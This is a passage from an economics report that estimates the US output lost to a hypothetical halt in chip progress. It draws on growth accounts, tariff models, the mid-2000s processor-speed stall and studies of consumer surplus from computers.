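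Roughly a third of the fall in chipmaking's contribution to TFP growth, from 0.37 points to 0.14, came from the US industry shrinking relative to the economy. US chip output fell from 0.80% of business value added to 0.52%. If it had stayed at 0.80%, the contribution would have fallen only to about 0.22. A country with no chip factories would record no TFP growth from making chips, but it would still lose from a halt in chip progress. An estimate for the whole world would also have to count the gains in Taiwan, South Korea and everywhere else that makes chips.

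Errors in measuring trade prices also distort the US figures. Byrne and colleagues cite research by Feenstra and others which found that these errors accounted for about a fifth of the apparent rise in US TFP growth after 1995, so some of the boom's productivity growth may not have happened in the United States.

Many American companies design chips or electronics and pay foreign factories to make them. Statisticians often classify these "factoryless manufacturers" as wholesalers, because on paper they buy goods and resell them. A chip designer's progress can then be counted as productivity growth in wholesale trade. This may have exaggerated the productivity growth of the wholesalers at the top of the industry ranking. In discussing wholesale and retail trade, Jorgenson and colleagues name Cisco, which designs networking equipment, as one of the leading firms.

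Official statistics can also miss progress in chips altogether. Byrne and colleagues expected falling chip prices to make navigation equipment, medical electronics and industrial machinery cheaper for the same quality, but in most cases the official prices of these goods rose. If the goods were in fact getting cheaper for the same quality, the official figures for output and productivity growth were both too low.

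#### Gains among the companies that use computers

Some of the benefit of computing may appear much later, in industries far from electronics. A retailer that links its tills to its warehouses needs computers, but it must also retrain staff and redesign its deliveries. The national accounts now count software, research and development, and artistic works as investment, but not retraining or reorganisation. In 2007, software was almost the only intangible investment they included. Oliner and colleagues, writing that year, cite an estimate that US businesses spent about $1 trillion a year in 2000–03 on the missing kinds, including research. That was almost as much as businesses spent on the buildings, equipment and software that the accounts did include. When the reorganisation raises productivity, growth accounting records the gain as TFP growth in retailing rather than as a contribution from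 computers.

This could explain why labour productivity growth rose from 2.51% to 2.86% a year in the early 2000s even though the IT contribution fell by 0.72 points. The contribution from TFP growth outside the IT industries rose from 0.36 to 1.17 points, which more than offset that fall. Companies may finally have been getting full value from the computers they had bought in the 1990s.

Oliner and colleagues found some evidence against that reading. An industry's use of IT was linked to its productivity growth in the 1990s but not after 2000. The industries whose profits had fallen most by 2001 tended to have the largest productivity gains in the next few years, which looks more like cost-cutting. Both explanations could be partly true, since a company under pressure to cut costs may do it with computers it already owns. If the first explanation is right, a halt would eventually cost more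 than the IT contribution suggests, because the later gains among users would shrink too.

Free services, such as a map on a phone, have no price, so GDP includes little of what they are worth to the people who use them. The accounts that Byrne and colleagues use also cover only businesses, so they count a server in a company's data centre as capital but leave out a family's laptop and anything the family does with it.

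#### Attribution is not causation

All these omissions would lead growth accounting to understate the value of better chips. A more basic limitation is that it divides past growth among its sources, while the cost of a halt depends on how much growth the halt would prevent. This could make estimates of that cost too high or too low.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis found that total factor productivity (TFP) grew faster than average between 2021 and 2024 in nine of the 11 industries that use AI most. It warns that this doesn't mean AI caused the growth. These industries include software publishing and computer systems design, which might have done well anyway. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, note that the national accounts have no separate entry for AI. In their main statistical model, AI is associated with higher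 productivity, but the association is weaker in an alternative model.

IT capital can grow in two ways, which a halt would affect differently. Suppose a company has 100 servers. It can double its computing capital by replacing them with 100 that are twice as fast, or by buying another 100 of the same model. The contribution to growth is the same either way. A halt would rule out the first option, but the company could still choose the second if it paid for the extra servers and the electricity to run them. It could also spend the money it would have spent on faster chips on better software or other equipment. To the extent that companies could make these substitutions, the 0.22 points from IT capital overstate what a halt would take away.

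## Estimating the output lost to a halt

A halt would leave the US economy roughly 1.5% to 6% smaller after ten years than it would otherwise have been, assuming chips would have kept adding to growth at about the rate of recent decades. This range comes from a simple illustrative calculation made for this report, not from a published study. The calculation subtracts part of computing's past contribution to growth from each future year and adds up the effect.

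### A calculation for the United States

Suppose a halt lowers growth by g percentage points a year. After t years, the share of output lost is:

share lost = 1 − e^(−g × t ÷ 100)

Here e is about 2.718, the number used to calculate continuous growth. If g is 0.4 and t is 10, the loss is 3.9%. This is slightly less than 4% because each year's loss comes out of an already smaller economy.

We can turn this into dollars using US GDP, which was running at $32.5 trillion a year in the second quarter of 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Quick Reference Tables GDP, Final Sales, Private Inventories, Consumption, and Investment*. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's latest release, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), reports that GDP grew at an annual rate of 6.2% in the third quarter, before adjusting for inflation, which brings it to about $33 trillion a year.

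| Growth lost each year | Output lost after 10 years | Output lost after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 points | 1.5% ($0.5 trillion a year) | 3.0% ($1.0 trillion a year) |
| 0.4 points | 3.9% ($1.3 trillion a year) | 7.7% ($2.5 trillion a year) |
| 0.6 points | 5.8% ($1.9 trillion a year) | 11.3% ($3.7 trillion a year) |

Each dollar figure is the percentage loss multiplied by the size of today's economy. At the middle rate, the loss after ten years is about $3,800 a year for each American. In the first year, it is about $130 billion, or less than $400 per person.

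Each rate corresponds to different lines in the growth accounts that Byrne and colleagues drew up for 2004–12. The lowest rate is TFP growth in making chips, at 0.14 points a year. The middle rate covers all IT except software, with 0.20 points from companies' use of computers and communications equipment, 0.14 from making chips and 0.06 from making the other hardware. The highest rate is close to the 0.64 points for all IT. These figures are for businesses outside farming and may not hold for the whole of GDP, but the official accounts for the whole economy in 1997–2024 give very similar totals.

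The lowest rate leaves out the gains from using better computers, and the highest includes the loss of software progress too. The middle rate seems the most natural starting point, although it treats all hardware progress as lost in a halt, including the part that comes from better screens, disks and cables. None of the three includes growth that more capable AI might have brought.

### When better technology also brings more investment

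The accounts separate investment from technology, but companies buy more computers partly because technology has made them cheaper. Economists can include this link by calculating an economy's steady state, in which every industry grows at a constant rate and each type of capital stock grows as fast as investment in it.

The simplest version has only one kind of good. Suppose TFP grows by 1% a year and capital earns 35% of all income. In the steady state, capital per hour grows as fast as output per hour, so:

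growth = 1% + 0.35 × growth

growth = 1% ÷ 0.65 = 1.54%

Technology directly supplies 1 point of this. The other 0.54 points come from investment that would not have happened without it.

Oliner and colleagues use a version with several kinds of capital and a separate chip industry:

growth of labour productivity = TFP growth + change in labour composition + the sum, over all kinds of capital, of (that capital's income share ÷ labour's income share) × (TFP growth in making it + chips' share of its cost × TFP growth in making chips)

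Both terms in the last bracket have a plus sign, because computers get cheaper when computer makers become more productive and also when chipmakers do. (In the full equation, Oliner and colleagues reduce each capital share slightly to allow for the disruption of installing new equipment. They lack the data to do this separately for each kind of capital, so in practice they use ordinary income shares.)

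In 2004–12, computer hardware accounted for 1.13% of all income, chips made up 22% of a computer's cost, and chipmakers' TFP grew by about 26% a year. If labour earned 65% of income, the chip term for computers is (1.13 ÷ 65) × 22% × 26%, or about 0.10 points a year. A halt would remove this as well as the 0.14 points from chipmaking itself and a further amount from communications equipment. The lowest rate in the table therefore looks too low for a period like 2004–12.

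Byrne and colleagues used the same model in 2013 to estimate how faster progress in IT would affect growth. In their faster-IT scenario, chip prices fall 6 percentage points a year faster than in their baseline, computer hardware prices nearly 4 points faster and software prices about 1 point faster.

| Percentage points a year | Baseline | Faster IT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity growth | 1.80 | 2.47 | 0.67 |
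| TFP growth in making IT | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| TFP growth in other industries | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Induced investment | 1.03 | 1.34 | 0.31 |
| Labour composition | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Only 0.08 points of the difference come from TFP in the IT industries, so the scenario doesn't show that slower chip progress would reduce growth by two-thirds of a point a year. The 0.27 points from TFP in other industries are an assumption. Byrne and colleagues supposed that faster progress in IT would spread to those industries, and gave them the highest TFP growth they considered plausible, two-thirds of the rate during the boom that ended in 2004. Companies in the model also invest more when TFP rises outside IT, so part of the 0.31 points from investment depends on the same assumption. Without it, the scenario would add less than 0.39 points.

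There is some evidence that IT helps other industries in this way. Oliner and colleagues found that productivity growth rose by 1.5 to 2 percentage points more from 1988–95 to 1995–2005 in the industries that relied most on IT in 1995 than in the rest. They warn that companies with a lot of IT may also have had better managers or reorganised more, so IT may not explain the whole difference. The link between IT use and faster productivity growth also disappeared after 2000. A spillover seems plausible, but nobody knows its size, which makes a large difference to the estimate of lost output.

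Oliner and colleagues call their steady-state results "structured guesses", not forecasts. The 2013 version has about 30 inputs. It gives growth of 0.88% a year when all of them are set to their lowest plausible values and 2.82% when all are set to their highest. The two inputs that matter most are labour composition and TFP growth outside IT. A halt would not obviously affect labour composition, and its effect on TFP growth outside IT is the open question.

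### The value of one year's better processors

*Semiconductors after Moore's Law* (Thompson, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2023), from the FutureTech group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives a much larger number. It estimates that each year of improvement in processors is worth between $600 billion and $1 trillion to the US economy. That is the present value of gains that continue forever, not a loss of 2–3% of GDP in every year of a halt.

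Thompson and colleagues used productivity data and patents to estimate how much of each industry's growth came from innovation in semiconductors. They separately estimated what buyers pay for faster, denser and more efficient chips, then connected the two estimates. They found that one year's innovations in chips and hardware design permanently raise output by $20 billion to $40 billion a year, and by another $8 billion to $16 billion as people find further uses for them, for a total of $28 billion to $56 billion a year.

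To put a single value on a stream of future gains, economists use discounting, which counts a dollar as worth less the later it arrives. At a discount rate of 5%, $105 next year is worth $100 today. A gain that repeats every year forever is worth:

value today = yearly gain ÷ discount rate

Dividing $28 billion by $600 billion gives a rate of 4.7%, and dividing $56 billion by $1 trillion gives 5.6%, so the valuation implies a discount rate of about 5%. At 3%, the same gains would be worth $930 billion to $1.9 trillion, and at 7% only $400 billion to $800 billion. (This treats the yearly gain as fixed. If it grew along with the economy, the 5% would be the discount rate minus the economy's growth rate.)

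The yearly figures match the growth accounts better. A loss of $28 billion to $56 billion is 0.08% to 0.17% of a $33 trillion GDP, which is near the lowest rate in the first table. A fairly low figure is to be expected, since Thompson and colleagues count only processors, not memory. Their estimate therefore largely agrees with the growth accounts, although it looks far more alarming.

Discounting also changes how the losses in the first table compare. At the middle rate, the $1.3 trillion lost in the tenth year is worth about $0.8 trillion today at a discount rate of 5%, and the $2.5 trillion lost in the twentieth year is worth about $1 trillion. At a discount rate of 2%, they are worth about $1.1 trillion and $1.7 trillion. Someone who cares nearly as much about 2046 as about today will therefore find a long halt much more expensive than someone who discounts the future heavily, even if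 both expect the same loss of output.

Thompson and colleagues wrote to argue for public investment in successors to CMOS, the standard technology for building transistors. They also estimate that a chip 100 times as fast would be worth more than $1 trillion to the US economy, 100 times the energy efficiency about $400 billion, and 100 times the density about $100 billion. All three together would be worth around $10 trillion, more than six times the sum of the three separate values. If that is roughly right, a halt that blocks every kind of improvement would cost more than separate estimates for speed, energy efficiency and density would suggest. But these values rest on regressions of chip prices on chip features, the method behind the dispute over Intel's prices, and nobody has seen how buyers would value a 100-fold jump in all three.

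### Why a chip tariff is a different kind of loss

A halt would make chips more expensive than they would be if progress continued. Tariffs also raise chip prices, so tariff models might seem to offer a shortcut to estimating the lost output. In June 2026, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US research institute that opposes chip tariffs, published *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports*. The paper estimates that a 25% tariff on all imported chips would reduce US GDP growth by 0.19% in the first year and 0.60% in the tenth.

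The first-year figure depends on two elasticities, which are numbers that give the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1%. The calculation has four steps:

1. Imported chips already faced an average tariff of 2.4%, so a 25% tariff raises prices by 22.6%.
2. When IT prices rise by 1%, purchases fall by 1.15%. Purchases therefore fall by 26%, which is $12.5 billion of the $48.1 billion of chips that the United States imported in 2025.
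3. The stock of IT equipment is $396 billion, so losing $12.5 billion shrinks it by 3.2%.
4. When that stock falls by 1%, GDP falls by 0.06%. The result is a loss of 0.19%.

Some of these steps are doubtful. If chips are 22% of a computer's cost, a 22.6% rise in chip prices raises the computer's price by about 5%, not 22.6%. The $396 billion covers only manufacturers' equipment, while the GDP loss is for the whole country. The estimates for later years are even harder to trust. ITIF estimates that the stock would shrink by 13.8% in the first year of the tariff, and one can reproduce that figure by assuming that equipment wears out at 22.8% a year and that imported chips are the only replacement. Under those assumptions, the stock would shrink by almost 11% even without a tariff.

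Even a perfect tariff model would describe a different kind of loss, because a tariff raises prices once. Chips keep improving, and buyers pay 22.6% more each year than they would without the tariff. Under a halt, the difference between what buyers pay and what they would have paid grows every year. If quality-adjusted chip prices would have fallen by 10% a year, buyers would pay about 23% more than on the baseline path after two years, nearly three times as much after ten and more than eight times as much after twenty. The 25% tariff is therefore about as bad for buyers as a halt after two years. Unlike a halt, the tariff also raises government revenue.

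ITIF adds up ten years of losses to get $1.6 trillion and expresses this total as 3.9% of GDP in the tenth year. The 3.9% in the first table, by contrast, is the loss in the tenth year alone. Adding up the losses from all ten years at that rate would give about a fifth of a year's GDP.

The elasticities are still useful for a rough check. Suppose a halt prevents chip prices from falling by 10% a year, the central guess for ordinary processors. Chips make up 22% of the cost of a computer, so the halt would prevent computer prices from falling by about 2.2% a year. Multiplying by 1.15 and 0.06 gives a loss of 0.15 percentage points of annual growth among companies that use computers. Slower progress in making chips would reduce growth by another 0.05 points or so, for a total of 0.2. Output would then be about 2% lower after ten years and 4% lower after twenty.

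This result depends heavily on how much of the equipment consists of chips. ITIF reports that chips can account for more than half of what an AI data centre costs to build and run. If chips made up that much of all IT equipment, the loss among users would be about 0.35 points a year instead of 0.15.

### How far the past predicts the future

All these calculations assume that chipmaking will keep adding to growth at its past rate, which would have worked badly in recent decades. In 1995, an economist projecting from the previous two decades would have expected chipmaking to add 0.09 percentage points a year to US growth, but it added 0.37. In 2004, the same method would have predicted 0.37, but chipmaking added 0.14. For a halt that began in 1995, the forecast loss after ten years, counting only chipmaking, would have been 0.9% of output, when the true figure was about 3.6%. For a halt that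 began in 2004, the forecast would have been 3.6%, when the true figure was 1.4%.

Forecasts of overall productivity growth have not been much more accurate. In 2007, eight outside forecasts collected by Oliner and colleagues averaged 2.3% a year. By early 2013, forecasts that Byrne and colleagues collected averaged 1.9%, while actual growth since 2004 had been only 1.56%. Byrne and colleagues concede that almost all analysts missed the major shifts of the past few decades.

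There is reason to expect another shift now, because the contribution of chips depends on how fast they improve and how much people spend on them, and spending is rising quickly. Investment in AI came to 1.2% of US GDP in 2025, according to ITIF. It also cites a forecast by the Semiconductor Industry Association and the consultancy Deloitte that sales of chips for AI data centres will grow tenfold between 2025 and 2028, to $1.2 trillion a year. By comparison, the world spent $792 billion on all chips in 2025. The association has an incentive to be optimistic, but even half that growth would make chips a much larger part of the economy than they were in 2004–12, so the same rate of improvement would add more to economic growth.

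Slower improvement would lower the contribution. If the share of spending doubled while yearly improvement halved, the contribution would not change. The same method was very wrong in 1995 and 2004, so the three rates in the first table are best treated as examples, and the true loss could fall outside the range they imply.

### Whether software and chip design could make up the difference

The table also assumes that nothing takes the place of better chips. The most obvious substitute is faster software. When hardware gets cheaper every year, a company has little reason to pay programmers to speed up a slow program, because it can wait for a better machine. A halt would give it more reason to pay them.

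Rewriting a program to run twice as fast is worth between six and seven years of hardware progress if computing would have become 10% cheaper each year, and just over two years if it would have become 26% cheaper each year, as chips did in 2004–12. But programmers' time is expensive, and each program has a limited amount of waste to remove. Rewriting would therefore help most in the early years of a halt, on software that many people use. Suppose it offset a quarter of the loss at the middle rate. Annual growth would then be 0.3 percentage points lower instead of 0.4, and output would be 3.0% lower after ten years and 5.8% lower after twenty.

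A halt could also slow software progress, because some new programs depend on faster machines. It's hard to say which effect would be larger. The middle rate amounts to a guess that they cancel out.

Better chip design can substitute for new process nodes only if the policy allows it. In 2006 Intel began raising clock speeds more slowly, and got more performance by putting several cores on each chip and improving the design of the cores. Byrne and colleagues estimate that the performance users got from Intel's processors still rose by about 30% a year from 2001 to 2012. The extra cores fit only because transistors had shrunk, but the improvements to each core came partly from better design. If governments blocked only new process nodes, designers could keep improving cores on existing nodes. A halt as defined here also stops new designs, so it would cost more than a ban on new nodes.

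### What a halt would save

The table leaves out the engineers and money that a halt would free for other work. If chipmakers spent about 17% of their revenue on research and development in 2025, as they did in 2009, they spent roughly $135 billion worldwide. They also spend heavily on factories for new nodes. If a halt saved as much on factories as on research, the total savings would be about $270 billion a year.

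The saving would be around 0.25% of world GDP, which is about $110 trillion. If a halt lowered world growth by 0.15 percentage points a year, the lowest rate in the table, the lost output would be smaller than the saving in the first year and larger in the second. Over ten years, the savings would offset about a third of the lost output. At the middle rate, they would offset a little over a tenth.

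These figures for the savings are generous, because chipmakers would still do some research to make existing designs more cheaply, and an expert in printing circuits a few nanometres wide may be less productive in another job. On the other hand, the 17% figure is old, and the AI boom has led companies to plan far more factories than they would have a few years ago. The savings would probably matter a good deal in a halt of a year or two and much less in one that lasted decades.

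### Whether the losses keep adding up

In the first table, each year of a halt removes the same amount of growth. The true loss would probably be smaller in the early years, because most companies would start with computers that are several years old and could still gain by replacing them with the newest model in production. At the rate of wear in ITIF's model, half of today's equipment would be gone in less than three years. If these replacements delayed the loss from using hardware by three years, output after ten years would be about 3.3% lower at the middle rate, instead of 3.9%.

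Progress might also have slowed without a halt. Suppose better hardware would have added 0.4 points to growth in the first year, with that contribution shrinking by 10% each year after. A halt would then leave output 2.6% lower after ten years and 3.5% lower after twenty, less than half the 7.7% in the table. The loss would stay below 4% however long the halt lasted.

Other effects would make the later years of a halt more costly. Thompson and colleagues find that improvements become more valuable as they spread to new uses, so each missing year of progress would cost more a few years into the halt than at the start. TFP growth outside IT would also slow if scientists and engineers in other fields needed better computers for their own discoveries, which is the reverse of the spillover in the faster-IT scenario.

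The output lost depends as much on what happens after a halt as on how long it lasts. If chips did not improve for ten years and then improved at their old pace, they would remain ten years behind permanently, and at the middle rate output would stay 3.9% below the baseline. If chipmakers caught up over the following decade, the gap would close. This might be possible if university researchers had kept working on new kinds of transistor and the makers of factory equipment had stayed in business. But equipment makers that expected to sell no new machines for ten years would have little reason to keep the people who know how to build them.

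## What happened when processor speeds stalled in the mid-2000s

Some of what a halt would do has already happened. Processor speeds stopped rising around 2004, although transistors kept shrinking. In Sweden, firms whose software suited the new kind of chip then raised their productivity faster than other firms. US productivity growth slowed at about the same time, and economists disagree about how much chips contributed.

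### Why speeds stopped rising

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes each second. Intel's Pentium 4 came out in 2000 at 1.4 gigahertz (GHz), or 1.4 billion steps a second. In 2002 Intel demonstrated a 4 GHz chip and said the technology could reach 10 GHz. But Intel gave up on faster Pentium 4s in October 2004 and launched a chip with two cores the following May (Thompson, *Moore's Law goes Multicore*).

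The obstacle was heat. A chip's power use, all of which ends up as heat, is roughly:

power = number of transistors × capacitance of each × voltage² × clock speed

If a new process node makes transistors 30% smaller in each direction, twice as many fit in the same area. Each has 30% less capacitance, so it needs 30% less charge per volt to switch. For decades engineers could also cut the voltage by 30%, which let them raise clock speed by about 40% with no extra heat. By the early 2000s they could hardly lower the voltage any further, because transistors built for very low voltages leak current even when they are off. At a fixed voltage, the same increases in transistor count and clock speed would have doubled the heat.

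Using the extra transistors for a second core produced less heat than doubling the speed of one core. Doubling a core's speed usually requires a higher voltage, and if voltage has to rise in proportion, power use goes up eightfold, whereas adding another core at the old speed only doubles it.

### Why most software gained little

A faster clock speeds up every program. A second core helps a program only if programmers have parallelised it, meaning that they have split its work into parts that can run at the same time. Amdahl's law gives the most a program can gain:

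speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ n)

Here p is the share of the work that can be split, and n is the number of cores. Thompson gives the speed-ups for Stata, a statistics program whose makers had rewritten it for multicore chips. The last two columns below come from applying Amdahl's law to those figures.

| Stata command | Speed-up on 8 cores | Implied share that can be split | Limit with unlimited cores |
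|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6.5 times | 97% | 30 times |
| Median command | 2.7 times | 72% | 3.6 times |
| ARIMA regression | 1.2 times | 19% | 1.2 times |

ARIMA, a method for analysing data over time, performs badly on multicore processors because each step depends on the result of the one before, so adding cores does not help.

Processor performance on the SPEC benchmarks grew by 52% a year from the mid-1980s until the stall, and by about 22% a year afterward. At those rates, a processor sold three years into the stall was about half as fast as it would have been under the old trend. Byrne and colleagues put the later growth closer to 30%, which would make the shortfall smaller. Under either estimate, progress slowed but did not halt. Even programs that used only one core gained from the larger on-chip memory.

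Pethokoukis (2022), in *What 'Shrek' has to do with Moore's Law*, describes how the film studio DreamWorks relied on steadily faster processors to make cloth, fur and water more realistic in its *Shrek* films. Computing power doubled from one film to the next, a pattern the studio called "Shrek's Law". To adapt after several years without the usual gains, DreamWorks began an expensive rewrite of its animation code in 2008, with help from Intel, and got a 70% improvement. The old trend of 52% a year had delivered that much about every fifteen months without any changes to the code.

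### The study of Swedish firms

The change hurt some firms more than others, depending on the software they had chosen before anyone knew that parallelism would matter. Thompson, who later led the study that valued a year of better processors at up to $1 trillion, used these differences to estimate how much computing power affects productivity. His approach avoids much of the problem Oliner and colleagues warned of, which is that firms with a lot of IT may also be better managed.

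Thompson combined three sources:

- company accounts, which give each firm's sales, labour, capital and materials, and so its TFP
- a market-research survey of the software in use at 6,600 Swedish workplaces from 2001 to 2007
- a survey of computer scientists, who rated how parallel each type of software was in practice, from databases to web browsers

Each workplace's score is the simple average of the ratings for the types of software it used. Thompson then compared workplaces with high and low scores by how much their TFP growth changed from the years before the switch to 2005–07. This difference-in-differences design removes any fixed difference between firms and any change that affects them all equally.

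Firms with more parallel software gained 0.75 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year for each standard deviation of parallelism, which is a large difference between firms. By 2007 their TFP was about 1.5% higher than it would have been otherwise. As a check, Thompson assumed the switch happened in 2002 instead, and the effect disappeared. The original result also held among firms in the same industry and year, so different trends in, say, banking and construction can't explain it.

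This is better evidence than a correlation between computers and productivity, but the measure of parallelism is crude. About 300 computer scientists received the survey, and only a fifth replied. They rated software as it was at the time of the survey because people in a pilot couldn't say how it had been in 2004. An unused web browser counts as much towards a firm's score as its main database. Only about 35% of the sample had accounts complete enough to use. Firms with more parallel software were also smaller and had fewer IT staff. Thompson controls for both differences, but the data start in 2001, so there is very little history to show that the two groups would have kept growing alike.

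The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Computer hardware earned about 1.1% of all income in the US accounts for this period. That share implies that a firm whose computers all became twice as useful would produce only about 0.8% more. Thompson finds an effect nearly twice as large by 2007, even though the advantage was much smaller and many firms must still have been using computers they had bought before the switch. Computers may matter far more than their share of income suggests, as they would if firms reorganise around them, or something else about these firms may have raised their productivity.

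Thompson calls the estimate a lower bound on what Moore's law did for firms, because firms with unparallelised software also got some benefit from the new chips. This is true for the firms in the comparison but may not be for the whole economy, because the study measures output by sales. A firm that could charge more because it served customers faster than its rivals would look more productive, even if part of its gain came at their expense. A halt would not give any firm this advantage over its rivals.

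All these numbers come from a preliminary draft. The public summary, *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (2023), repeats the main finding but not the numbers. *The impact of Moore's law on productivity slowdown and the labor share* may eventually provide a better test. In it, Emery-Xu, Lynch and Thompson are using a large technology survey to estimate how much computation adds to productivity at US public firms. In early 2026, Emery-Xu's website described the paper as undergoing a major rewrite and gave no results.

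### What smaller components made possible

Thompson's study is about speed, while Azar (2021), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, looks only at size. In *Moore's Law and Economic Growth*, Azar estimates how much lower productivity would be if electronics were as powerful as today but as bulky as in the 1960s. He attributes 11.74% to 18.63% of US TFP growth from 1960 to 2019, or 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points a year, to smaller components.

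In Azar's model, every product is a combination of components whose total weight can't exceed a limit. A 4,000-pound car can include a 2-pound electronic control unit but not a 5,500-pound supercomputer. As electronics shrink, more combinations fit within the limit. Each new combination might turn out to be a better way to make the product, so productivity rises with the number of combinations.

The weights come from shipping records for US imports. Azar takes the median weight of each industry's product and uses the heaviest recorded shipment as the limit for that kind of machine. Services don't appear in shipping records, so their limit is 30 pounds, about what a worker could carry in a knapsack all day. Azar then works backwards from 2019, doubling the weight of semiconductors every 18 months, and counts the combinations that would have been possible in each year. A regression linking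 these counts to each industry's TFP implies that 1% more combinations raises productivity by 0.004%. The lower estimate, 11.74%, excludes the benefit that one industry's gains bring to the industries it supplies, and the higher one includes it.

These percentages are less precise than they look. The records describe boxes and packages, so the median product in the telephone industry is listed at 10.9 pounds. For manufacturers after 1990, the estimated link between combinations and productivity is negative and not statistically significant. It seems sound that a computer has to fit inside a product before it can improve it, but the result is better read as "perhaps a tenth or a fifth" than as a figure with two decimal places.

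#### The saturation argument

The timing of the gains matters more for a halt than their total. *Computer Saturation and the Productivity Slowdown* (Azar, 2022) places most of them between 1985 and 2005. Before then, computers were too big for most uses outside heavy machinery. Offices, shops and banks then adopted desktop computers and laptops within about two decades. After the mid-2000s the gains were negligible, because nearly every industry already had electronics and shrinking them further brought only minor improvements. Azar suggests that this saturation explains a large part of the productivity slowdown.

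However, the model would produce a flattening like this whatever happened in the economy, because its list of components is fixed. If there are 20 components, products that can hold only one allow 20 combinations, and products that can hold two allow another 190. There are 1,048,575 combinations in all, and once a product can hold all 20 components, further shrinking adds no new combinations.

Azar also analyzes a version of the model in which new kinds of component keep arriving. In that version, growth continues as long as components shrink and eventually dies out if they stop. The model therefore implies that a halt would end this source of growth if people keep inventing new things to put chips in, but would cost almost nothing if they don't. The weight data can't show which case applies, because they describe only products that already exist.

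### Did slower chips cause the productivity slowdown?

The stall in processor speeds is unlikely to explain most of the fall in US productivity growth after 2004. In the growth accounts of Byrne and colleagues, the fall in IT's total contribution was a little over half the size of the fall in productivity growth, and part of it came from production moving abroad. The timing also fits poorly, because firms replace their computers over several years and the effect of a stall that began in 2004 should have built up slowly.

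Aum, Lee and Shin (2018) argue in *Computerizing Industries and Routinizing Jobs* that slower progress in computing mostly revealed a growth slowdown that had already begun. In their model, production depends on different jobs being done together, much as a warehouse needs both packers and managers. When machines make packers more productive, the warehouse needs fewer of them, and a growing share of its workers are in jobs where productivity rises slowly. Overall growth therefore declines over time. They find that this decline was already under way in the 1980s but that rapid progress in computers masked it until the 2000s, which makes the 1990s the unusual period.

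They also estimate what would have happened if the computer industry's own technology had stopped improving in 1980. By 2010, productivity would have risen by 13% instead of 20%, and output by 63%, about half its rise in the model with computer progress. Output in 2010 would therefore have been more than a quarter lower, a loss of about 1.1 percentage points of growth a year. That is nearly double the highest rate in the earlier table of losses from a halt, but their computer industry includes software, which a halt would not stop, and the period includes the whole boom of the 1990s.

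The strongest evidence against complete saturation is Thompson's finding that firms able to use the extra cores pulled ahead. This should not have happened if firms had already taken nearly all the gain from computing by 2005. *Cloud Computing and Firm Productivity* finds that US public firms that adopted cloud computing in the last decade became more productive, but this is weaker evidence because renting computers can help a firm even if the computers are no better than before. Thompson and Azar may also both be right, since an office can have all the small computers it can use and still want faster ones.

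Other possible explanations for the productivity slowdown have little to do with how fast chips improve. *Worker Quality, Matching and Productivity Slowdown* (2025), for instance, examines the role of top workers and how well firms match workers to one another. Slower improvement in chips probably contributed to the slowdown, but nobody has shown how much.

### What each reading predicts for a halt now

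If the slowdown in chip improvement held back productivity in the 2000s, a halt would hold it back again, though the effect might be smaller because ordinary processors have less improvement left to lose. The stall cut annual performance growth from 52% to about 22%. A halt today would cut it from roughly 11% to zero, based on how quickly performance at a fixed price grew in the 2010s. That drop is about half as large on a log scale. *The End of Moore's Law and the Future of Computers* (Pethokoukis and Thompson, 2022) gives another measure, by which processors were improving by only 3.5% a year, and the drop would be about a sixth as large as the one in the 2000s. On this reading, the economy has already borne part of the cost of a halt, and that part should be counted in the baseline.

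A halt would have wider effects than the stall did. After 2004, firms could still parallelise their software to gain from each new generation of chips with more cores. Google, Amazon and Tesla also designed specialised chips for their own work. Under a halt, firms could only rewrite their software. They might get some warning, whereas the switch to multicore surprised even Intel, which didn't release its first tools for writing parallel programs until 2007.

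If saturation explains the slowdown, a halt would cost little while people kept using chips as they do now, but much more at the start of a new wave of adoption. By Azar's estimates, a halt in 1985 would have looked cheap, because computers had done little for most industries by then, but it would have prevented most of the gains that miniaturisation later brought. On this reading, the cost of a halt now depends more on whether AI is the start of another such wave than on how fast ordinary processors are improving.

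## Phones, computers and the value consumers get from them

Consumers would lose more from a halt than GDP would show, because better phones and computers are often worth far more to people than they pay. One study found that by 2004 personal computers were worth the equivalent of 2–3% of US consumer spending to their users, although only about 0.6% of that spending went to them. The memory-chip shortage that began in late 2025 gives a rough idea of what happens when devices stop getting cheaper. Sales of phones under $200 are falling sharply, while sales of iPhones have hardly changed.

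### A small demand example

Suppose five households would pay at most $2,000, $1,200, $800, $500 and $300 for a new laptop. Each buys one if the price is below its limit.

| | Price of $1,000 | Price of $400 |
|---|---|---|
| Households that buy | 2 | 4 |
| Total spending | $2,000 | $1,600 |
| Consumer surplus | $1,200 | $2,900 |

When the price falls to $400, surplus rises by $1,700 even though spending falls by $400. The first two households would have bought a laptop anyway, and each saves $600, for a total gain of $1,200. The next two gain the other $500 and own a laptop for the first time. A halt that kept the price at $1,000 would cost the four households $1,700 in surplus, even though spending on laptops would be $400 higher.

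Real GDP captures part of this gain, because it counts four laptops as twice the output of two. But it can miss most of the gain from a new product, because price indexes leave out a product until statisticians add it. *Measuring the Welfare Gain from Personal Computers* (Greenwood and Kopecky, 2007) cites Hausman's finding that mobile phones entered the US consumer price index about 15 years after they went on sale.

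The gap is even wider for free or very cheap online services. *How much is social media worth?* cites an estimate that users of the auction site eBay gained a median surplus of $4 per transaction in 2003, and $7 billion in total.

### What computers and phones have been worth

Greenwood and Kopecky tried to measure the whole surplus from personal computers in the United States, from the launch of the Apple II in 1977 to 2004. Over that time quality-adjusted prices fell by about 25% a year, which made computers more than 700 times cheaper. The study assumes that a consumer's satisfaction depends on computers and on everything else:

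satisfaction = a × c<sup>1−r</sup> ÷ (1−r) + (1−a) × (n + v)<sup>1−r</sup> ÷ (1−r)

Here c is everything else the person buys, n is the quantity of computing, and a and r describe the person's tastes. The important term is v, a very small number that allows for people buying no computing until the price is low enough, as happened before 1977. Without v, the first small amount of computing would be so valuable that everyone would buy some at any price.

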